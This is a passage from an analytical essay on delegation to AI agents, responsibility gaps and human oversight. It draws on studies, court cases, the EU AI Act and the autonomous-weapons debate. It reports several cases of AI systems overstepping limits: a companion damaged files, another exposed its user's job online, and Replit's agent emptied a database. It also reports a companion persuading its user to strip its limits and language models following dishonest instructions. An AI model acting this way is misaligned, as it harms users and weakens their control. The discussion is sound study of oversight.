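A participant who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to write down the lie, whereas one who turns a dial towards profit gets the same money without having to say how. That is probably a large part of the explanation, though some participants may also have taken a dial marked with profit as permission to use it. The sums were small, and people may behave differently in an office than in a laboratory. But people usually instruct software agents by giving them goals, and a manager who tells an agent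 to "get the numbers up" is in much the same position as a participant with the dial.

This case has no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the participants could predict quite well what the machine would do and chose the setting for that reason. In further experiments, language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Guardrails, such as warnings against cheating, reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. A colleague who is asked to lie may refuse, and this check on dishonesty is weaker when people delegate to a program.

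### "Something he decided at that moment"

The participants with the dial left a choice open, and the machine made it. People who leave a choice open for kinder reasons may come to see the result as the machine's own decision. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions, programs they treated as partners or friends. The companions ran on general language models, and the women had added features such as memory, tools, and timers that activated the program while they were away.

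One participant, P10, had once mentioned a school she regretted not attending. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website, which moved her. The interviewer asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered the search. She said it did not, because the program only woke him, and how he used the time was "something he decided at that moment".

Her distinction is partly accurate. She had built the timer, and no one had told the program to look up the school. But she had also given it the memory of that conversation and a tool for searching the web, and a developer had trained the model that connected them. The owner of a Nest thermostat didn't choose 5:40 a.m. either, and the difference is that people rarely thank a thermostat.

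The researchers also inspected the code, prompts and settings of twelve open-source projects, without running them. Many of these systems share an arrangement in which code creates an occasion to act and the model decides what to do with it. In dylan-heartbeat, the model has to produce a specific marker to stay silent, and anything else it produces goes to the user's phone. A message that seems to show affection may therefore be due in large part to a default that somebody else chose. Another companion, Miru, runs a check in ordinary code before it sends a message, but its messages look like dylan-heartbeat's to the person reading them.

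The women knew that they were dealing with software, and most kept some control over it. One companion could order takeaway food but had to ask before it paid. Another damaged files on its user's computer, so she changed its access to read-only. That limit holds because the computer enforces it. A third companion revealed its user's occupation in a public forum, and afterward she relied on an understanding that it would consult her. Such an agreement works only as long as the model follows it, as Lemkin also found.

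Companions can also influence how much control their users keep. One woman deleted much of her companion's instruction text at what she called its "strong suggestion". She may have been right to, but a system that can persuade its user to remove its limits needs some limits that the user can't remove in a weak moment.

The sample was ten women from one social media platform, nearly all in romantic relationships with their AI companions, so it can't show how most people think about agents. The women were also mostly giving their companions credit, and people may be quicker to credit a machine for a kindness than to blame it for a loss. Feng and colleagues cautiously conclude that outcomes which developers, users and models produce together may come to look like the agent's own decisions. One participant, P10, let her companion write to pen pals and arranged things so she wouldn't have to read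 the letters. If one of those letters hurt somebody, telling the recipient that the companion had made the decision himself would be little help.

### A chatbot, an airline and a Californian defence

Air Canada made a similar argument in a dispute over a fare. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. That was wrong, and the correct policy was on another page of the website. The airline refused the refund.

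In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

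The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal still found that the airline had been careless. But it held the airline responsible to Moffatt without needing to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or whether any employee could have predicted it.

California has a similar rule in its statute AB 316, in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the most convenient version of the fourth question people ask after an accident, "Wasn't it the machine?", though the machine may still have played a part in the harm.

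AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The person suing still has to prove her case, and defendants may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to someone else's fault. The law also doesn't decide how a developer, a company that adapted the model and the user should share the cost. If Lemkin had lost his data for good and sued Replit under this law, the company couldn't have argued in its defense that its agent had acted on its own, but it could have argued that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. The court would then have had to decide how much a company must be able to predict, which is the question Matthias started with.

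## Why people still decide, and whether they must

People made decisions in all seven cases, even when a machine worked for days on one instruction. The Uncertainty Project's *Autonomous agents in decision making*, an essay about decisions in organisations, makes a general claim of this kind. It describes a spectrum from tools that extend the body to separate agents that act for their users, and adds that this "doesn't change the need for decision making". That could mean any of these:

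- People do still decide something, however independent the machine is.
- Results are better when people decide.
- People ought to decide, even if a machine would get better results.

People still decide something when a device or agent acts on its own, but they may not decide what it later does. Somebody bought the thermostat and turned its dial, and Sumner chose to translate Bun into Rust. Somebody also chose where to bury a landmine, but nobody decides anything about the person who steps on it years later. The essay compares using an agent to managing a team, since a manager also delegates work she can't do herself, and it warns against handing over work that keeps people in touch with the important decisions. Anyone who wants people to do more than give the first instruction has to argue that results would otherwise be worse, or that we owe somebody a human decision.

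### What a machine's model leaves out

Every machine that makes choices works from a model of its situation, even if the model is only a temperature and a schedule. Robert Hoffman and David Woods argued in 2002 that a machine doesn't detect the limits of its own model, so people have to keep the model consistent with the world. Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and it couldn't have detected this omission by itself.

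*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a more frightening example. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. A program could have made that comparison if somebody had thought to write one. But people could also consider whether an attack was likely that day, which the warning systems had no data on.

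A model can also become wrong because other people react to the machine. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three competing reservation programs in San Francisco that learn to make phantom bookings so that their users always get a table. The restaurants' programs respond by overbooking, and diners can't get into restaurants that have empty tables.

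The usual mathematics of training leaves this out. It uses a fixed probability, P(s′|s, a), that the world moves to state s′ if the program takes action a in state s. Once people and other programs adapt, that probability also depends on the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The more aggressively the program exploits a pattern in past data, the faster others change the pattern. The restaurant story is invented, but Trivedi and colleagues also cite pricing programs that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

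People don't know the limits of their own models either. The crew of flight 447 never recognised the stall, whereas the autopilot disconnected when its speed readings disagreed. A restaurant owner might not foresee phantom bookings any better than her software. The argument therefore supports a check by someone who doesn't share the machine's information and assumptions and has time to use what she knows, but not putting a person in front of every decision. The Uncertainty Project quotes the business writer Roger Martin, who advises people to avoid AI for unusual cases and mentions a cyclist swerving in front of a car. But Waymo's driverless taxis have had fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers, so people aren't always better at handling unusual cases.

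### Who weighs the aims

A program can estimate how likely a convicted burglar is to reoffend, but it can't settle how much that risk should add to his sentence. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, point out that the answer depends on what punishment is for, so there may be no correct sentence for a program to predict. The risk also depends partly on the sentence. He may be less likely to reoffend if he gets training in prison, and more likely if he spends his time there with experienced criminals.

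American courts have allowed judges to use such estimates. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a risk score from a program called COMPAS because it gave the judge "more complete information". Solove and Matsumi worry that the score also leads the judge to focus on the risk of reoffending rather than on how much that risk should matter.

People could weigh the aims in advance, though. A legislature could decide how much the risk counts and have a program apply that weight to everyone. This would have an advantage over a judge who never says how much weight she gives the risk. The Swedish screening programme did something similar when it decided which scores needed a second radiologist.

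But people often don't know what they want until a case comes up. The joinery firm hadn't considered whether a fitter could do two small jobs in one morning until the agent found overlapping bookings. A university may want good grades, unusual experience and a balanced class, but only discover how much of one it would give up for another when it compares two applicants. So someone has to be available to revise the rule, though not to approve every case, and people whom the rule fits badly need a way to reach that person.

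### "A computer can never be held accountable"

The Uncertainty Project credits "a wise person at IBM" with the statement, in a 1979 manual, that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision.

The evidence that IBM produced this page is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces it to a picture posted on Twitter in February 2017 by @bumblebike, who said it came from internal IBM training. Somebody had found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archive searched for it several times without success, although branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. Book and Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) identifies the same account and dates the post to 17 February 2017. The page may well be genuine, but all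 the evidence comes from one person, and nothing shows that it was company policy.

Its argument would be just as good or bad if somebody had made it up in 2017. It needs an extra premise, that only someone who can be held accountable should make decisions. One reason to believe this is that people take more care when they may have to answer for a mistake. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, replies that punishing someone socially is only a means to an end. He thinks people already hold computers to far higher standards than they hold other people, and can monitor and correct computers more easily. If a few of a company's 20 million employees gave terrible advice, the company wouldn't kill and replace all 20 million, but it can do the equivalent with a chatbot.

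Masley is right that a company can correct a program in ways it could never correct an employee. But even after a program that misled a customer is replaced, a person or a company still has to compensate her and explain what happened. That doesn't require a person to have made the original decision. No employee of Air Canada decided what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, but the airline still had to pay him.

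Following the slogan literally could make things worse. A company might have a clerk approve thousands of decisions that he has no time to check. The clerk would then be a moral crumple zone, someone who can be blamed for decisions he had little control over, and the decisions would be no better.

### Killing by machine

The arguments so far concern the results of decisions, or somebody's duty to answer for them. In the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision, some people argue that a machine's decision can be wrong in itself. They say that even a weapon that never mistook a farmer for a soldier would still wrong the soldiers it killed.

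Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a version of this argument in 2013, when he said that a person should decide whether to use lethal force and bear the weight of each death. A soldier who aims at someone can recognise him as a person and decide not to shoot. A machine that matches his shape and movements to a stored pattern can't recognise him as a person, so he may die without anybody having considered whether he should.

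Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, emphasises that soldiers sometimes kill out of fear, anger or revenge, while a robot doesn't need to protect itself and could wait longer before firing. Erich Riesen adds in a 2022 article that autonomous weapons which reliably followed the laws of war would spare soldiers the psychological and moral harm of killing. Riesen wants to relieve soldiers of a burden that Heyns thinks somebody must carry. Danaher made a similar case for letting machines take over tragic choices in hospitals.

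Ordinary weapons are a problem for Heyns's argument. An artillery crew fires at coordinates and may know nothing about the people who die there. Somebody decided that the place was worth attacking, but a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon also chooses an area and a time. The difference lies in how much she knows about the people it will find. When a ship's defences automatically shoot down an incoming missile, nobody is denied consideration, because the target isn't a person. But if a drone searches a town for armed men for two days, the commander may know almost nothing about the man it kills, who might be guarding his shop.

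Following the dignity argument could also mean more civilian deaths, if the machines are more careful than soldiers. Suppose an army could show that its drones killed half as many civilians as its soldiers did. It would be hard to tell the people who would otherwise die that a human decision mattered more. Such a claim would be difficult to prove, though, because armies can hardly run a randomised trial in combat. Amanda Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons, warned in 2019 against relying on human dignity alone, partly because the idea is so vague. Her warning seems sensible, because dignity gives a reason against using drones to hunt people who match a description, but it probably can't settle the question when many lives are at stake.

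American policy is compatible with both views. The Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each target.

A milder version of the argument applies in civilian life. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. It also cites Reuben Binns, who argues that justice in individual cases requires human judgement when the decision involves ethics and context. In some studies, people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. That feeling might fade as such evaluations become common, but someone who loses her benefits because of an unusual family situation may reasonably want to explain her situation to a person who can change the decision.

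### Whether people improve the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, each of which measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. The differences below are in standard deviations, so that results such as accuracy and speed can be averaged together. A positive number means that the combination did better.

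| | Experiments up to 2023 | Generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the analysis | 74 papers | 420 papers |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with people or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People therefore did better with AI than without it, but on average the stronger of the two working alone would have done better still. The earlier analysis found that this depended heavily on which was stronger. The combination beat both, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better.

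Two tasks from the same study illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the earlier analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, doesn't know which of the AI's answers to overrule.

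This is strong evidence that giving a person the last word doesn't always improve a decision, but it doesn't show that people should stop deciding whenever a program scores higher. Most of the earlier experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of answers and used measures such as accuracy. They couldn't measure whether anyone had chosen the right aim or would answer for a mistake. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or a picture, people and programs together appeared to do better than either alone, but that gain could have been due to chance.

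The newer analysis has its own weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

Dividing the work between people and AI may help, instead of having a person review everything. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. The Swedish screening trial partly divided the work this way, but it had no group in which the software read the images alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software.

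Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the software is, but in the 2024 analysis, confidence levels and explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, so explanations may be more useful with generative AI.

### Replacing awful humans

If people make a good program worse, that seems a reason to remove them. Solove and Matsumi call this reasoning the "Awful Human Argument". People are biased, tired and inconsistent, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hopes algorithms can remove noise, his term for unwanted variation between judgements of similar cases.

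Solove and Matsumi answer that a program makes a different kind of decision from a human judge, not the same kind with fewer faults, because it depends on what somebody could turn into data. For example, a law school's program that picks applicants likely to pass the bar exam and earn a high salary may reject someone who would pass with extra help, or who wants to work for little money at a legal aid office. Checking how well the program predicts exam results and salaries wouldn't reveal these losses.

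They also argue that a program can spread a bias further than any person could, since one faulty program may reject the same kind of applicant at hundreds of companies, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only the people who apply to her. This is a serious point, but researchers can also test a program on thousands of invented applications and correct it everywhere at once, which is impossible with hundreds of recruiters.

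Solove and Matsumi's defence of inconsistency seems weaker. They say that inconsistent decisions can soften the harm of bias and may reflect real disagreement in society. But a defendant before a harsh judge gains nothing from another judge's leniency. Their contrast between numbers and human detail also fits a scoring formula better than a recent language model, which can at least process an applicant's letter. It is still hard to find out how much the letter affects the model's output, or why.

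Their argument covers decisions about people, and they accept that accuracy matters most for landing a plane. They also don't think that adding a person to a program solves the problem. They cite an experiment in which the warnings about COMPAS that the Wisconsin court requires had no significant effect on participants' decisions.

### When the law requires an overseer

Many governments nevertheless rely on a person to catch a program's mistakes. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise the discretion of the person in charge, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

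An agency can easily get around a rule against solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". Giving the employee real discretion doesn't necessarily help. Police in London trusted a facial recognition system so much that they judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled risk scores that favoured release. Judges may have good reasons to depart from a score, but it is hard to defend their tendency to be harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score.

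Green concludes that such policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and software companies shift blame to the employees who use the program. But he also reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their program's errors. The Swedish radiologists also dismissed many false alarms. People can oversee a program in some jobs, so an agency should have to show that they can do it in the job in question.

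Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias.

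The European Commission's *Article 14* page also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have checked it separately. The EU AI Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities where the law considers the double check disproportionate, although a false match could do great harm there.

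Article 14 requires that somebody be able to step in, but generally not that a person approve each decision, which is more realistic for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. But awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard if warnings change as little as they did in the COMPAS experiment. A stop button is also of little use to someone who notices the problem too late, as Lemkin did.

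Companies don't have to comply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, 2026). Mammography software will probably fall under the later date, because it is a medical device.

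### Three policies

In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) argues that AI should remain a tool under firm human control. She rejects the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and the popular idea that people and AI collaborate. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on what it does, and she says current machines can't do these things.

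Her framing makes it harder for a company to blame its software, much as the Californian law does. As a policy, though, it leaves the main question open. Requiring a person to attend to a tool whenever it acts would forbid even Drebbel's furnace, but if a tool only has to serve human purposes, a driverless taxi is one too. Calling Replit's agent a tool would not have stopped it from emptying Lemkin's database.

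Mitchell and colleagues propose a more specific limit. They distinguish five levels of agent, from a model whose output has no effect on how a program runs to one that writes and executes new code. They would stop before the last level, because a system with complete freedom to write code could override the limits that people set. They examined how autonomy affects values such as privacy, efficiency and safety, and found no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify the risks.

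The paper defines a fully autonomous agent in two ways. In its table, the agent only has to create and run new code, which would include the copies of Claude that translated Bun. Elsewhere, the code must also go "beyond predefined constraints", which probably excludes them, since Sumner limited what they could do and could stop them. The second definition makes more sense, because the danger lies in escaping limits and not in writing code. But it is harder to enforce, because somebody has to predict whether the limits will hold.

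Mitchell and Ghosh prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. A year later, they helped write a paper warning that supervising agents can wear people down. This warning doesn't refute their earlier proposal, but it means a ban on full autonomy would leave much of the problem unsolved.

A third possibility is to let machines act alone where they have been shown to do it well. Britain's law on automated vehicles takes roughly this approach. Here is how each policy might apply to some examples, though the policies' supporters could disagree about the details.

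| | Keep AI a tool | Don't build fully autonomous agents | Allow autonomy where performance is proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joiner's program answers customers unseen | Only if general rules count as control | Yes, if it can't change its own limits | After a trial run with few mistakes |
| Software clears a mammogram that no radiologist reads | Probably not | Yes, since it doesn't write code | Not on the Swedish evidence, which didn't test this |
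| A taxi drives without a person in the driver's seat | Only in the loosest sense of a tool | Yes, for the same reason | Where its crash record is good enough |
| An agent writes and runs code on any system it can reach | No | No | Hardly ever, because nobody could test enough of what it might do |

Proof of performance seems the best starting point for routine tasks with a clear measure of success. This fits the finding that people can worsen the results of a program that performs better than they do. But the proof has to come from conditions like those in which the program will work, and it may stop being valid because, as Trivedi and colleagues explain, people change their behaviour once a program is in use. Rare disasters are also a problem, because a program can do well for years before one happens. And if everyone stops practising the task, there may be nobody left who can take it back.

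Somebody also has to decide what counts as proof. Green proposes that government agencies be required to justify in writing why a program suits the decision, and to show evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the program. The evidence for a driverless bus could include crashes per million miles, but people would have to agree on what makes a prison sentence good before they could evaluate a program that sets sentences.
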